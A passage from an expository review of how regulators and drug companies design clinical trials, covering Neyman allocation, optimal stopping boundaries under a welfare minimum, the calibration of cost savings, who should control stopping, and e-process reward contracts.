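which is smallest, for a given total, when *n*₁ : *n*₀ = *σ*₁ : *σ*₀. So the share of participants on the new treatment should be *σ*₁/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₀). This is the Neyman allocation, which *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* (2023) traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman. If outcomes vary equally in both arms, it is the familiar half-and-half split. If the standard deviation is 30 on the new treatment and 15 on the old one, a trial of 300 people should put 200 on the new treatment, and an equal split would need about 333 people to be as precise.

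It is less obvious that this split stays optimal when the company wants approval, the regulator wants something else, and the trial can stop at any time. The argument that it does builds on *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2019), which studied a single decision-maker learning from several sources. It found that the best way to divide attention between the sources doesn't depend on the results so far, the decision problem or when the decision-maker stops.

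With bell-curve priors and noise, the uncertainty left after a trial depends on the number of participants in each arm, not on their outcomes. Two trials that have reduced the uncertainty by the same amount have the same distribution of estimates, even if they split participants differently. The split only affects how many participants are needed to reach a given level of certainty, and the Neyman allocation always needs the fewest. So a company can copy any stopping plan from another split under the Neyman allocation, with the same chance of approval, the same expected welfare and no more participants. This holds for any *B*, *c*, *λ* and regulator's goals, provided that both sides care about the treatments only through the difference between them.

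The result needs a condition on the prior. Prior knowledge can be treated as a number of imaginary participants already enrolled in each arm. The Neyman allocation is right from the first real participant only if the imaginary ones are already in Neyman proportions. (Adusumilli and Vemulapati state the condition as equal prior information on both arms, which is equivalent only when the arms are equally variable. The version here follows from the general formula in their appendix.) Otherwise, the company first enrols people in one arm only, until real and imaginary participants together are in the right proportions. For example, if the arms are equally variable and prior knowledge is worth 100 participants for the old drug and 20 for the new one, the first 80 participants all get the new drug. A real regulator might well object to 80 patients without a control group, since patients who enrol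 early can differ from those who enrol later.

Neither side's payoff counts the people in the trial. *Clip-OGD* (2023) points out that a trial has to give many people the worse treatment to estimate the effect precisely. For a common disease, the patients who come after the trial far outnumber those in it, so ignoring the participants changes little. For a rare disease, the trial may include a large share of everyone who will ever be treated, so a regulator that counted them could want a different split.

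### When the trial stops

The company and the regulator have different interests in when the trial stops. At each moment, the company weighs ending the trial against paying for more evidence. Adusumilli and Vemulapati show that the best rule has an approval boundary and a rejection boundary, both of which change over time.

Both boundaries move towards zero as the trial goes on. Each new participant costs the same as the last but moves the estimate less, because the estimate already rests on more evidence. Ignoring the prior, the thousandth participant shifts the estimate about a tenth as much as the hundredth did. An estimate still close to zero after a thousand people probably means the true effect is small, so the decision matters little and the company might as well stop. The boundaries narrow in this way because the prior is a bell curve. In the running example, every product either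 clearly works or clearly doesn't, so a belief of 50% after a thousand participants means only that the evidence happened to balance. The next hundred people would be as informative as the first hundred, so the boundaries stay level.

The approval boundary is never further from zero than the rejection boundary, and whenever *B* is positive it reaches zero after a finite time. Both facts come from the company's private benefit. Suppose the effect is measured in points on a symptom scale, *B* is $50 million, and the price of welfare *λ* is $25 million per point. In the weighted objective, approving a product with an estimate of *m* is worth

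$50 million + $25 million × *m*,

and rejecting it is worth nothing. So the company, even after allowing for the welfare minimum, would like approval for anything with an estimate above −2 points. The regulator insists on zero. That gap is why a company with an estimate just below zero keeps going, while a company just above zero can collect right away.

Now suppose the rejection boundary has risen to −2, the estimate is at zero, and the company is considering enrolling more people. From here on, the trial can end only with approval at an estimate of zero or more, or with rejection at an estimate between −2 and zero. Rejection would give up an approval that would still have added to the weighted objective. The estimate's expected future value is its present value, so on average approval later is worth no more than the $50 million that approval is worth now. More evidence can't raise the expected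 payoff, and it costs money, so the company stops as soon as the estimate reaches zero. The same is true at every later time. In general, the approval boundary is at zero from the time the rejection boundary reaches −*B*/*λ*, if not before.

Under the welfare minimum, a product whose trial runs long can be approved with an estimated effect of zero, because early approvals must clear a higher boundary and offset it in the average. In conventional trials, the estimate needed for approval shrinks as the number of participants grows but never reaches zero. Quadrupling the number of participants halves it in a trial of fixed size at the usual significance level. In the O'Brien–Fleming design, a common choice for trials with interim analyses, doubling the number is enough to halve it.

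A higher minimum pushes both boundaries outwards. If the minimum stays the same, a larger private benefit *B* makes the company keep experimenting for longer when results are poor. The approval boundary can move either way, because a larger *B* makes the company keener to stop on good news, which lowers the boundary, but the multiplier *λ* must also rise to keep welfare at the minimum, which raises it. When *B* is positive, the approval boundary is always lower than for a decision-maker with the same *λ* and no private benefit.

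The regulator needs no self-discipline to make the final decision, because it approves exactly when approving looks better than rejecting. This is an advantage over strict pass marks. But the minimum works only if the company has to follow the protocol that the regulator cleared, as Adusumilli and Vemulapati assume. Early in the trial, the approval boundary is above zero, and a company whose estimate is just above zero would want to stop and apply, since the regulator would then prefer to approve. In practice, the regulator would have to be willing to refuse a product with a positive estimate because its trial ended ahead of plan.

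### Which private interests cause the conflict

In Adusumilli and Vemulapati's model, earnings that rise in proportion to the effect don't bias the company towards approval, because they have the same form as social welfare and add to the weight *λ*. A company with no other private benefit breaks even on approval at an effect of zero, as the regulator does, and its two boundaries are mirror images. It may want a smaller trial than the regulator does, because it pays for the participants. A fixed benefit moves the company's break-even point below the regulator's, and the results in the last few paragraphs all follow from that gap.

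The gap would widen if profits rose at an increasing rate with the drug's effect, as Adusumilli and Vemulapati acknowledge. A drug with an estimated effect of zero may still turn out to be a breakthrough. If breakthroughs earn very large profits and failures cost little, approval at an estimate of zero is worth more than *B* to the company.

The model also lets the two sides weigh errors differently, through a number *α* between 0 and 1. An approved product with effect *μ* scores *αμ*, and a rejected one scores −(1 − *α*)*μ*. At *α* = 1 this is ordinary welfare, in which rejection scores zero. At *α* = ½ the regulator gets as much credit for rejecting a harmful drug as for approving one that helps by the same amount.

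Changing *α* doesn't move the boundaries as long as *λ* stays the same. Compared with ordinary welfare, the scores of approved and rejected products both change by −(1 − *α*)*μ*, so the change doesn't depend on the decision. On average, it doesn't depend on the trial either, because the prior determines the average effect of the products that enter. Since the company can't influence this change, its best trial stays the same. The value of *α* can still matter indirectly, because a given minimum may correspond to a different *λ*. This effect also disappears when the prior is centred on zero and the minimum is set at the level of a conventional trial.

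This result is narrower than it sounds because, for every value of *α*, the gap between the right decision and the wrong one is the full size of the effect, whether the mistake is a wrongful approval or a wrongful rejection. A regulator that thought a point of harm was twice as bad as a point of missed benefit would reject products with small positive estimates when it was still unsure about them. Its cut-off would no longer be zero, and the boundaries would move.

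### From a continuous stream to real participants

Real participants arrive one at a time or in batches, and their outcomes may not follow a bell curve. Adusumilli and Vemulapati show that the continuous model is a good approximation when each participant costs little compared with the value of approval and the trial is large enough to detect small effects. No real trial that meets the minimum can do much better for the company than the continuous solution, and a simple imitation of it comes arbitrarily close as the trial grows:

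1. Put the next participant on the new treatment if its share so far is at or below the Neyman share, and otherwise on the old one.
2. Update the estimate of the effect.
3. Stop when the estimate crosses either boundary, with the approval boundary raised slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations.

Raising the approval boundary slightly keeps the final estimate away from zero, where the regulator would be indifferent and might decide either way. In simulations with yes-or-no outcomes, the regulator's and experimenter's payoffs approached their theoretical values as the number of participants grew.

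The company rarely knows the standard deviations beforehand. Adusumilli and Vemulapati suggest splitting the first group of participants evenly, estimating the standard deviations from their outcomes and using those estimates from then on. Their theory treats the standard deviations as known, so it can't measure the loss from having to estimate them. *Adaptive Neyman Allocation* measures this loss, but only for the split. With *T* participants enrolled in *M* stages, the loss relative to knowing the standard deviations from the start shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power −(*M* − 1)/*M*. For 300 people, that factor is about 6% with two stages and 2% with three, before multiplying by a constant.

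For yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, the approximation always gives a half-and-half split because it assumes that the two treatments have nearly the same success rate, and therefore nearly the same standard deviation. The assumption is reasonable when 50% of patients recover on one drug and 55% on the other, but not for a very effective vaccine. If 1% of unvaccinated people and 0.05% of vaccinated people catch a disease, the standard deviations differ by a factor of more than four, and Neyman's formula would put about 82% of participants in the placebo arm.

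## What would the welfare minimum save, and what does the estimate assume?

To estimate what their rule would save, Adusumilli and Vemulapati put figures from real drug trials into the model. They compare two trials with the same expected welfare. In one, the company enrols 300 people and stops. In the other, the company watches the results come in and stops at whichever boundaries suit it best under the welfare minimum. They use these inputs:

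- A conventional trial has 300 participants, the median for Phase 3 trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov over the past 20 years.
- Each participant costs $41,000, the median in a study by Moore, Zhang and Anderson (2018), *Estimated Costs of Pivotal Trials for Novel Therapeutic Agents*.
- The private benefit of approval is $46.3 million.
- Products' true effects follow a bell curve centred on zero. Its standard deviation is 3.12 times the standard error of a conventional trial, which is the typical gap between the trial's estimate and the truth. This prior comes from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, a large collection of medical trial results.
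- The welfare minimum is what a conventional trial would deliver under that prior. It works out at 1.19 standard errors per product tested, with rejected products counting as zero.

In a million simulated trials, the company needed about 156 participants on average, 48% fewer than the conventional trial, which saves nearly $6 million per trial. About 86% of the trials ended before the 300th participant. The approval boundary reached zero at about 530 participants, so a company still running its trial at that point could win approval with an estimated effect of zero. A conventional test of that size would require an estimate 1.96 standard errors above zero, but a product doing that well would already have won approval in the company's trial.

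### Who gains from the smaller trials?

With the minimum at the conventional level, patients get the same expected benefit as before and companies keep the savings. If the regulator instead raised the minimum until the company's trial was as large, on average, as a conventional one, welfare would rise by only 3.2%. Adusumilli and Vemulapati conclude that drug companies bear most of the cost of conventional trials' inefficiency.

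The gain to patients is small because, under this bell-curve prior, most products are either clearly better or clearly worse than the existing treatment, and 300 participants are usually enough to tell which. Even a regulator that knew every product's true effect would achieve only 5% more welfare than the conventional trial does.

Even so, the 3.2% can be worth the cost of the extra participants. If outcomes are equally variable in both arms, it comes to about 0.4% of a standard deviation in the outcome per future patient, averaged over all the products tested. For a disease with a million future patients, the total benefit equals that of improving 4,400 people's outcomes by a full standard deviation, and the extra participants cost about $1,350 for each of those 4,400 people. For a disease with 5,000 future patients, the equivalent is 22 people, at about $270,000 each. A minimum at the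 conventional level may therefore be reasonable for a rare disease and too low for a common one.

### Where does the $46.3 million come from?

Nobody has measured what companies earn from approved drugs that do not work. Adusumilli and Vemulapati start from $802 million, the average prize in Tetenov's calculation. That figure was originally an estimate of the cost of developing an approved drug. *The price of innovation* (2003) used a survey of ten companies about 68 drugs to estimate average spending at $403 million per approved drug, including the money spent on drugs that failed. Adding an 11% annual return on that money up to the date of approval brought the total to $802 million, in 2000 dollars.

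Tetenov justifies using this cost as a stand-in for profit with a study of drugs launched in the early 1990s, whose net revenues were worth $525 million at launch, against research costs of $480 million. The estimate of this cost has since tripled. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) puts it at $2,558 million in 2013 dollars. The newer figure better matches Moore and colleagues' participant costs, which date from around 2017.

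The $802 million covers everything an average approved drug earns, but the model needs only the part that a company would earn even if the drug did nothing. Adusumilli and Vemulapati get this by dividing by the square root of 300, about 17.3. Their reasoning is about how quantities grow with the size of a trial:

1. If *n* people is the right size for a trial, the number of future patients is roughly *n*^1.5, and the effects worth detecting are roughly 1/√*n* of a standard deviation.
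2. The profit that depends on a drug's effect is proportional to the effect and to the number of patients.
3. To be on the same scale as that profit, the fixed benefit should be about 1/√*n* of what the company would earn from a drug with an effect of a full standard deviation.

But the average approved drug doesn't have an effect that large. By the same reasoning, its effect is about 1/√*n* of a standard deviation, so its effect-related profit is on the same scale as the fixed benefit. If an average approved drug earns $802 million, the argument seems to make the fixed benefit a sizeable share of that, rather than a seventeenth. An argument about growth rates can't determine the exact share, though. Adusumilli and Vemulapati also defend the number on the grounds that they judge a share of about 6% plausible.

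In the appendix to their paper, they repeat the exercise for the two extremes, with no fixed benefit and with the full $802 million as fixed benefit:

| Private benefit | Average participants | Trials that end before 300 participants |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | about 132 (56% fewer) | 90% |
| $46.3 million | about 156 (48% fewer) | 86% |
| $802 million | more than 300 | 70% |

With a private benefit of $802 million, the median trial still has only about 180 participants, but a minority of very long trials raises the average. Approval is worth so much to the company that it keeps enrolling people after poor results. It could meet the welfare minimum with a conventional trial, but it prefers to spend more on participants to get more approvals.

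Adusumilli and Vemulapati consider the $802 million version unrealistic, and they report that halving or doubling the $46.3 million barely changes the boundaries. Dividing the newer cost estimate by 17.3 would give about $148 million, more than three times their figure, so the saving would probably be smaller than 48%.

### Are 300 participants at $41,000 each realistic?

Moore and colleagues estimated costs by entering the features of 138 trials into commercial trial-pricing software, as they didn't have companies' accounts. The trials supported 59 drug approvals in 2015 and 2016. The median estimate was $41,117 per patient, and the middle half ran from $31,802 to $82,362. If the 48% reduction held across that range, the saving would be between $4.6 million and $11.9 million per trial.

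These are average costs: a trial's total cost divided by its number of patients. The total includes the cost of opening and closing study sites, which a company pays even if the trial ends early. The cost in the model is that of one more participant, which is probably lower, so the real saving may be smaller than $6 million.

On the other hand, the estimate may understate the savings because it assumes a conventional trial of only 300 participants. Moore and colleagues cite a median of 446 patients for the trials behind approvals from 2005 to 2012. At $41,000 per participant, a 300-person trial costs $12.3 million, while the median trial in their own data cost $19 million.

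The model also assumes that the company sees each participant's outcome before it enrols the next one. If patients need a year of follow-up, the company may have enrolled another hundred by the time the early results justify stopping, and it will pay for them too.

### Do published trials give a fair prior?

The prior is based on van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020), *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*. They collected 23,747 randomised controlled trials (RCTs) from the Cochrane database and estimated the size of the true effects relative to each trial's standard error. They assumed that the published estimates were unbiased.

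The prior in the calibration is wider than the reported one, with an overall standard deviation of 3.12 rather than about 2.1. The difference may come from how Adusumilli and Vemulapati rescaled the prior. A standard deviation of about 3 does fit the 178 placebo-controlled Phase 3 trials in *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020), which are more like the trials a drug regulator sees.

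The shape of the distribution matters more. Adusumilli and Vemulapati justify a single bell curve partly by its good fit to large collections of trials, but van Zwet and colleagues needed a mixture of four. About a third of trials belong to a curve with a standard deviation of only 0.64, and 7% to one with a standard deviation of 5.56. Most treatments in the mixture differ very little from the alternative, and a few differ enormously. The median Cochrane trial had only a 13% chance of detecting its treatment's true effect, whereas the median chance would be about 56% under the single curve with a standard deviation of 3.12.

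Under the four-curve prior, a conventional trial delivers about 86% of the welfare that perfect knowledge would, compared with 95% under the single curve. Better trials could raise welfare by up to 17% instead of 5%, so patients might have considerably more to gain than the estimated 3.2%.

Centring the prior on zero is partly a convention because, as Van Zwet and colleagues point out, the sign of an effect depends on which treatment the researchers happened to subtract from which. Adusumilli and Vemulapati reply that the estimated average is close to zero anyway. An analysis of 860 published and unpublished Phase 3 trials independently supports this, since the trials' results were also roughly symmetric.

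If researchers published only their successes, the prior would overstate how often treatments have large effects. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) checks the Cochrane data for selective reporting, using a measure that equals 1 when there is none. The estimated ranges all include 1, with upper limits between 2 and 3, so there may be some bias, but probably not much.

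Products that companies never tested are a harder problem for the estimate, because the Cochrane trials cover only products that somebody thought worth testing under the old rules. A welfare minimum could attract a different mix of products.

### What if the company knows more than the regulator?

Whether the rule would work depends most on the assumption that the company and the regulator share a prior, meaning the company knows no more about its product than the regulator does. As in the running example, a company can gain by inflating that prior.

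Suppose the products in some class have an average effect of zero, but a company persuades the regulator that the average is one standard error above zero. If the minimum stays at 1.19, a trial of about seven people would appear to meet it but would actually deliver less than 40% of it.

Tying the minimum to the agreed prior, as the conventional-trial benchmark does, protects against an inflated prior because the minimum then rises too, from 1.19 to 1.75. A company running a fixed-size trial would again need 300 participants, and patients would lose almost nothing. A trial that can stop early would be less protected, because the company would start closer to the approval boundary.

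Private knowledge about a single product is harder to guard against. A company may know that its product has no effect, while the regulator's prior is centred on zero. The approval boundary is never further from zero than the rejection boundary, so this product has at least an even chance of approval. With a private benefit of $46.3 million, that chance is worth at least $23 million, so the company profits from running the trial unless it needs more than about 560 participants on average. Under the usual test, the same product would have a 2.5% chance of approval, worth about $1.2 million, so the company wouldn't run a $12.3 million trial.

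Adusumilli and Vemulapati reply by pointing to Phase 2 data, earlier trials and companies' duty to disclose what they know. They also argue that two sides with the same information can discuss it until they agree. They cite a theorem Robert Aumann proved in 1976, which shows that two rational people who start from the same prior and know each other's conclusions can't go on disagreeing.

The theorem is weak support because it assumes a shared prior and honest reporting of beliefs, and a company whose approval depends on the prior has a reason to misreport its beliefs. Phase 2 data are better evidence, but they tend to overstate a drug's effect because companies take a drug to Phase 3 when its Phase 2 results look good. Van Zwet and colleagues estimate that a result that just reaches significance typically overstates the true effect by a factor of 1.7. They suggest using the Cochrane prior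 to shrink such results, and a regulator could do the same with Phase 2 estimates before using them as a prior.

### The FDA's guidance on Bayesian trials

Some of this is already on the FDA's agenda. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on using Bayesian methods for the main analysis of trials that support approval. The FDA intended the guidance to meet a commitment in its user-fee agreement with the drug industry, and said the methods may be especially valuable for rare and childhood diseases, where there are fewer patients to enrol. The FDA's summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), lists the main topics, including borrowing data from earlier trials and choosing the criteria for success.

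The FDA labels the draft non-binding and not for implementation. The comment period ran until 13 March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *FDA Embraces Bayesian Math to Fast-Track Drug Approvals* (2026). The European Medicines Agency has promised a draft paper on its own position by 2027.

According to Adusumilli and Vemulapati, the FDA's draft allows companies to base a prior on Phase 2 data or earlier trials, and tells them to leave time to agree on it with the agency. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *FDA signals long-awaited embrace of Bayesian methods in drug and biologic trials*, reads the draft as requiring companies to justify how they use earlier data and show that it won't bias the results. That may be hardest for rare diseases, where the FDA sees the most promise, because there are few earlier trials to borrow from.

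Adusumilli and Vemulapati criticize the Bayesian approach, as regulators use it, for keeping an arbitrary pass mark. A Bayesian trial usually succeeds if the probability that the effect exceeds some value is high enough. For the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, the regulator required a 99.5% probability that efficacy was above 30%. Adusumilli and Vemulapati see no better basis for choosing such a number than for choosing 5%, and doubt that one number could suit every drug.

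### Approval at an estimate of zero

Their own rule sets a much lower bar for approval. The regulator approves a product even if its estimated effect is exactly zero, when there is a 50% probability that it is worse than the existing treatment. The rule has no separate cap on false approvals.

The conventional trial in their comparison has the same low bar, with the regulator approving after any positive estimate. The trials that companies run for the FDA differ because the usual test requires an estimate 1.96 standard errors above zero. Under their prior, the usual test would produce about 16% less welfare, because the regulator would reject many products that are probably good. A trial of only 53 people with approval after any positive estimate would match the expected welfare of a 300-person trial with the usual test. Lowering the bar would therefore save far more participants than stopping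 early does.

A regulator would have good reasons to refuse that trade. Moore and colleagues point out that the trials behind approvals also provide the most authoritative evidence of a drug's harms, and 53 people are too few to reveal a rare side effect. Also, after a 300-person trial, about 10% of the products approved on any positive estimate would be worse than the existing treatment, compared with about 0.4% under the usual test.

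Adusumilli and Vemulapati reply that a mistake at an estimate near zero does little damage. Under their prior, the harm from the bad 10% is only about 2.4% of the benefit from the good products, so even a regulator that counted harm double would lose little. They add that the FDA already relaxes its standards when patients urgently need a treatment, as it did for Exondys 51, a muscular dystrophy drug, and Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth.

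But this defence assumes that welfare depends only on the drug's effect, so approving a useless drug counts as no loss. Patients and insurers pay the $46.3 million that a company earns from a useless drug. A regulator that counted this spending as a loss to patients would set its bar above zero, and the company's trial would have to produce stronger evidence.

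## Who should decide when a trial stops?

Under the welfare minimum, the company follows a stopping plan that the regulator cleared in advance. Alternatively, the company could stop whenever it liked and apply for approval. The regulator could also announce how convincing the evidence must be and let the company decide how to meet that standard, or it could read the results as they arrive and keep asking for more data.

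### One decision-maker

In the simplest version of the problem, one person both pays for the evidence and makes the decision, so there is no conflict of interest. The statistician Abraham Wald, whose formulas gave the trial sizes under the welfare minimum, solved this version in the 1940s. As evidence arrives, the person can approve, reject or buy a little more at any moment. When a product either works or doesn't, the best plan sets an upper and a lower threshold in advance and keeps them fixed throughout the trial. The person approves when the probability that the product works rises to the upper threshold and rejects when it falls to the lower one.

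To illustrate the benchmark, suppose approval earns the company $100 million, a working product is worth $200 million to patients after they have paid for it, and a null product costs them $200 million. A single decision-maker who collected everyone's gains and losses would make $300 million from approving a working product and lose $100 million from approving a null one. If a trial of the ordinary size costs $10 million, the decision-maker approves once their belief that the product works reaches 96% and rejects once it falls to 1.2%. If the trial costs $50 million, these thresholds move closer together, to 72% and 6.1%.

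### Splitting the roles

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, divide Wald's decision-maker in two. The company pays for the research and gains a fixed amount from approval. The regulator cares about patients and pays nothing for the research. Both start from the same prior and see every result. The company can always give up, since nobody can make it keep paying, so what varies is who controls the approval end:

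- The company decides. It can apply only once, and the regulator must then say yes or no. This restriction helps the company, because a regulator that refuses gets no further data.
- The regulator commits. Before the trial starts, it fixes the belief at which it will approve.
- Neither side commits. The regulator can turn the company down and wait for more evidence, and the company can then continue or quit.

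The table shows the first two for the running example, in which 30% of products work. Henry and Ottaviani rank the arrangements by the combined gain, which is the patients' gain plus the company's profit, averaged over all products.

| Cost of an ordinary-sized trial | Who decides | Approval at | Company gives up at | Working products approved | Null products approved | Combined gain per product |
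|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | One decision-maker | 96% | 1.2% | 292 | 13 | $75 million |
| $10 million | Company | 50% | 1.5% | 294 | 294 | $54 million |
| $10 million | Regulator commits | 99% | 4.0% | 271 | 2 | $71 million |
| $50 million | One decision-maker | 72% | 6.1% | 261 | 101 | $46 million |
| $50 million | Company | 50% | 6.5% | 270 | 270 | $42 million |
| $50 million | Regulator commits | 82% | 14% | 193 | 42 | $39 million |

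A company that decides for itself when to stop a trial applies for approval as soon as the regulator is barely willing to grant it, as in the persuasion problem. As research gets cheaper, the company gets closer to the 600 approvals it would get with an unrestricted design. Kamenica and Gentzkow had to assume that the company commits to a design, but Henry and Ottaviani conclude that when research is nearly free, a company gets the same result by choosing moment by moment whether to continue.

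A regulator that commits to an approval standard has to weigh the benefit of approving fewer ineffective treatments against the risk that the company will give up on effective ones. In the $50 million case, raising the required probability that the treatment works from 82% to 90% would cut approvals of ineffective treatments from 42 to 17. But the company would stop the trial when that probability fell to 18% instead of 14%, and approvals of effective treatments would fall from 193 to 153.

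When neither side commits, this example produces no trials at all. The regulator loses nothing by waiting for more evidence, so it always gains by asking for a bit more, whatever belief the company reaches. The company foresees this and never starts. The outcome is less extreme in Henry and Ottaviani's own model, where both sides discount the future, meaning they value a later gain less than an earlier one. Delay then hurts the regulator, so it eventually approves, though at a stricter standard than the one it would have promised. Promising the easier standard makes both sides better off, because the company is more likely to win approval and persists longer. This holds whatever research costs.

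The choice between the company and a committed regulator depends on the cost. In the table, the regulator does better at $10 million and the company does slightly better at $50 million. Henry and Ottaviani prove that this reversal is general. The company gives up too early under every arrangement, and a stricter standard makes it give up even earlier. When evidence is expensive, a single decision-maker would also approve on weaker evidence, so the regulator's strictness is itself a mistake.

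The reversal depends on counting the company's profit as a social gain, including what it earns from useless drugs. When the company decides, patients get no benefit on average in either half of the table. With a committed regulator, welfare as defined in the running example is 269 per thousand products at $10 million and 150 at $50 million. The reversal is fragile even on the combined measure. If a working product were worth $250 million to patients and a null one cost them $250 million, the regulator would do better at $50 million too.

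Henry and Ottaviani show that when prices are high, a regulator that counted research costs and company profits may commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply, to discourage companies from testing unpromising drugs. It may also block some trials altogether, which they liken to the FDA's power to put a trial on hold. The FDA used that power on 8.9% of 1,410 applications in 2013. The comparison is loose, because FDA holds are based on the safety of participants, and the agency later let about half of those trials go ahead.

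### Can lawsuits or withdrawal replace the approval standard?

In the models so far, approval is final. In *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2021), everyone keeps learning once a product is on sale. The regulator can order a withdrawal if the belief falls far enough, and the courts can charge the company for the time a harmful product is on the market.

Their answer depends on how much of a working product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If none of it does, a charge equal to the full harm aligns the company's interests with society's. The company can then decide when to stop testing, when to launch and when to withdraw, without an approval standard. Company control is then ideal, even though it left patients with nothing in the table.

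If outsiders get a modest share of the benefit, the regulator needs an approval standard, a withdrawal standard and liability. With both standards at the ideal level but no liability, the company would test for too long, because it doesn't bear the harm from a bad product. Moderate liability corrects that. If outsiders get a large share, the company tests too little, and liability would discourage it further. The best policy then drops liability and sets both standards below the ideal level.

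Liability and withdrawal orders affect a company's choices differently even when they take a product off the market at the same time. A company facing only a withdrawal order keeps everything it has earned until then, so a launch is worth more to it. It therefore keeps testing for longer when results are poor and, if testing is cheap, launches on weaker evidence.

The US Supreme Court protected makers of approved medical devices from lawsuits in 2008 but refused to protect drug makers in 2009. Henry and colleagues' model supports such protection only where the external benefits are large. They cite COVID-19 vaccines, for which several governments promised manufacturers legal protection, as an example. The model probably overstates the need for liability because it assumes that the company's income doesn't fall as bad news about the drug emerges, whereas real doctors may stop prescribing it.

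### Lowering the standard after bad news

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, asks what approval standard a regulator should commit to if that standard can depend on the whole course of the trial.

Suppose first that the company can refuse only at the start and must then continue until the regulator stops the trial. McClellan shows that a constant approval standard is best in this case. In the $50 million example, the regulator approves when the belief that the product works reaches 86%, and makes the company continue until the belief falls to 5%. It approves 265 working products and 42 null ones, for a welfare of 223. The company breaks even on average but would prefer to quit at about 16%, so the regulator must be able to hold it to the agreement.

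A real company can quit. The best constant standard is then 82%, as in the table, and welfare falls to 150. But rejecting a product when the company is about to quit wastes an opportunity. The company would carry on for an easier standard, and the regulator would like more evidence that it doesn't have to pay for:

1. The regulator starts with a standard of 82%. Of a thousand products, 235 reach it and 765 fall to 14%, where the company is ready to quit.
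2. For those 765, the regulator lowers the standard to 65%. The company now continues until the belief falls to 9.4%.
3. Another 64 products reach the lower standard. About 42 of them work and 22 don't.

Welfare rises from 150 to 170. The first 235 products are unaffected, so the gain comes entirely from trials that would otherwise have ended. The regulator could repeat the step at 9.4%, and again after that.

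McClellan proves that the best rule keeps the approval standard fixed until the company is about to quit. From then on, each time the evidence reaches a new low, the regulator lowers the standard just enough to keep the company going. The regulator never raises the standard again, even if the evidence recovers, and rejects the product once lowering the standard further would do more harm than good. The rule depends only on the current evidence and its lowest point so far.

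In the example, this rule raises welfare to about 209, so the regulator recovers most of what it lost when the company became free to quit. The standard starts at about 98% and ends at 50%, and the company gives up at 6.5%. The flat stretch disappears here because the regulator loses nothing from delay.

The rule also changes the comparison with company control. At $50 million, the combined gain is now about $42 million per product under both arrangements, but patients get all of it under the falling standard and none of it when the company decides. Henry and Ottaviani argue that company control still does better on their measure if research is expensive enough, because the regulator never lowers its standard below the point where it is indifferent. They are right, but a regulator that cares about patients has no reason to let the company decide.

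As a result, products approved after long, difficult trials are more likely to be ineffective. A product that passes immediately has a 98% chance of working, while one that barely passes at the end has about a 50% chance. Under a constant standard, both would be equally likely to work.

McClellan sees the same logic in the way drug companies rerun failed trials. Suppose a trial multiplies the odds that a drug works by 20 if it succeeds and divides them by 5 if it fails. If the first trial fails and the second succeeds, together they multiply the odds by only 4. By keeping the same pass mark for the second trial, the regulator has lowered its overall standard. He also points to the FDA's 2018 proposal to remove one of the criteria for success in Alzheimer's trials, after many failures had discouraged companies. The proposal covered a whole class of drugs, whereas his model follows a single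 drug.

### Does the regulator have to keep its promise?

A regulator that has lowered its standard would be tempted to raise it again once the results improved. McClellan shows that, if the company has no private information, the two sides can reach the same outcome without a binding promise as with one. Henry and Ottaviani find the lack of commitment so damaging because they consider only behaviour that depends on the current belief, so a regulator's past promises can't affect what anyone does next. McClellan lets behaviour depend on the history of the trial, so a regulator can lose by going back on its word.

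Another advantage of his falling standard is that the regulator approves or rejects at the same beliefs whatever the prior. The best constant standard depends on the prior, because a regulator that starts out more hopeful has less reason to set an easy standard for the company. Even under the falling standard, the amount of evidence needed to reach those beliefs varies with the prior, so a company can still gain by exaggerating its product's chances at the start.

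### When the company knows more

McClellan then assumes the company has private evidence about how promising its product is, such as results from animal studies. The regulator would like to approve promising products faster, but every company would claim its product is promising.

His solution is a fast track with a penalty. A company that reports a promising product gets a low initial approval standard and a failure threshold. If the evidence falls to that threshold, the regulator sharply raises the standard instead of rejecting the product. The standard then gradually falls as more bad news arrives.

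Companies that exaggerate are more likely to face the penalty. Suppose the fast track approves a product when the evidence has multiplied the odds that it works by 4, and ends when the evidence has divided those odds by 4. A product that works hits the failure line first 20% of the time, and one that doesn't work hits it first 80% of the time. A company that honestly claims a 60% chance that its product works expects a 44% chance of hitting the failure line. A company that claims 60% but privately believes 30% expects a 62% chance. So the regulator can choose a penalty that the honest company accepts and the other doesn't.

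The FDA's fast-track programme, like the model, offers a faster process, which a drug can lose if its results disappoint. But the agency admits drugs because they treat serious conditions that lack good treatments, and doesn't ask how confident the company is. McClellan suggests extending the idea to other drugs.

When the company and the regulator have the same information, higher research costs for the company always hurt the regulator. When the company has private information, higher costs can help the regulator, because only a confident company will keep paying for research. The regulator also does better with a company that knows for certain whether its product works than with one that knows only the prior probability that it does, since a company that knows its product doesn't work quits sooner. But private information also means that the regulator has to commit to its rule, because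 the best rule may require it to approve a product that it expects to do slightly more harm than good.

### Paying for evidence whenever the company stops

All these rules need a prior. Chugg and colleagues avoid needing one by extending Bates and colleagues' menu of rewards to trials that can stop at any time. The company pays an entry cost once, chooses from a menu of reward processes and collects a reward that depends on the evidence so far. The regulator can also set its own stopping rule in advance.

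An ordinary significance test fails when the company decides when to stop. If a company with a null product checks its results against the 5% level after every patient, and can keep enrolling for as long as it likes, it will eventually pass. A contract that deters null products must therefore keep their expected reward at or below the entry cost, no matter how the company decides when to stop.

Chugg and colleagues prove that, when the company is paid at the end, a contract does this if and only if each reward process, divided by the entry cost, is an e-process. An e-process is an e-value that updates with each result and still averages at most 1 for a null product, no matter when the company stops. Suppose 60% of patients improve on a working drug and 40% on a null one. The score starts at 1 and is multiplied by 3/2 after each patient who improves and by 2/3 after each who doesn't. For a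 null drug, the next score averages 0.4 × 3/2 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1 times the present one. The score therefore averages at most 1 whenever the company stops, so choosing when to stop can't make a null drug profitable on average.

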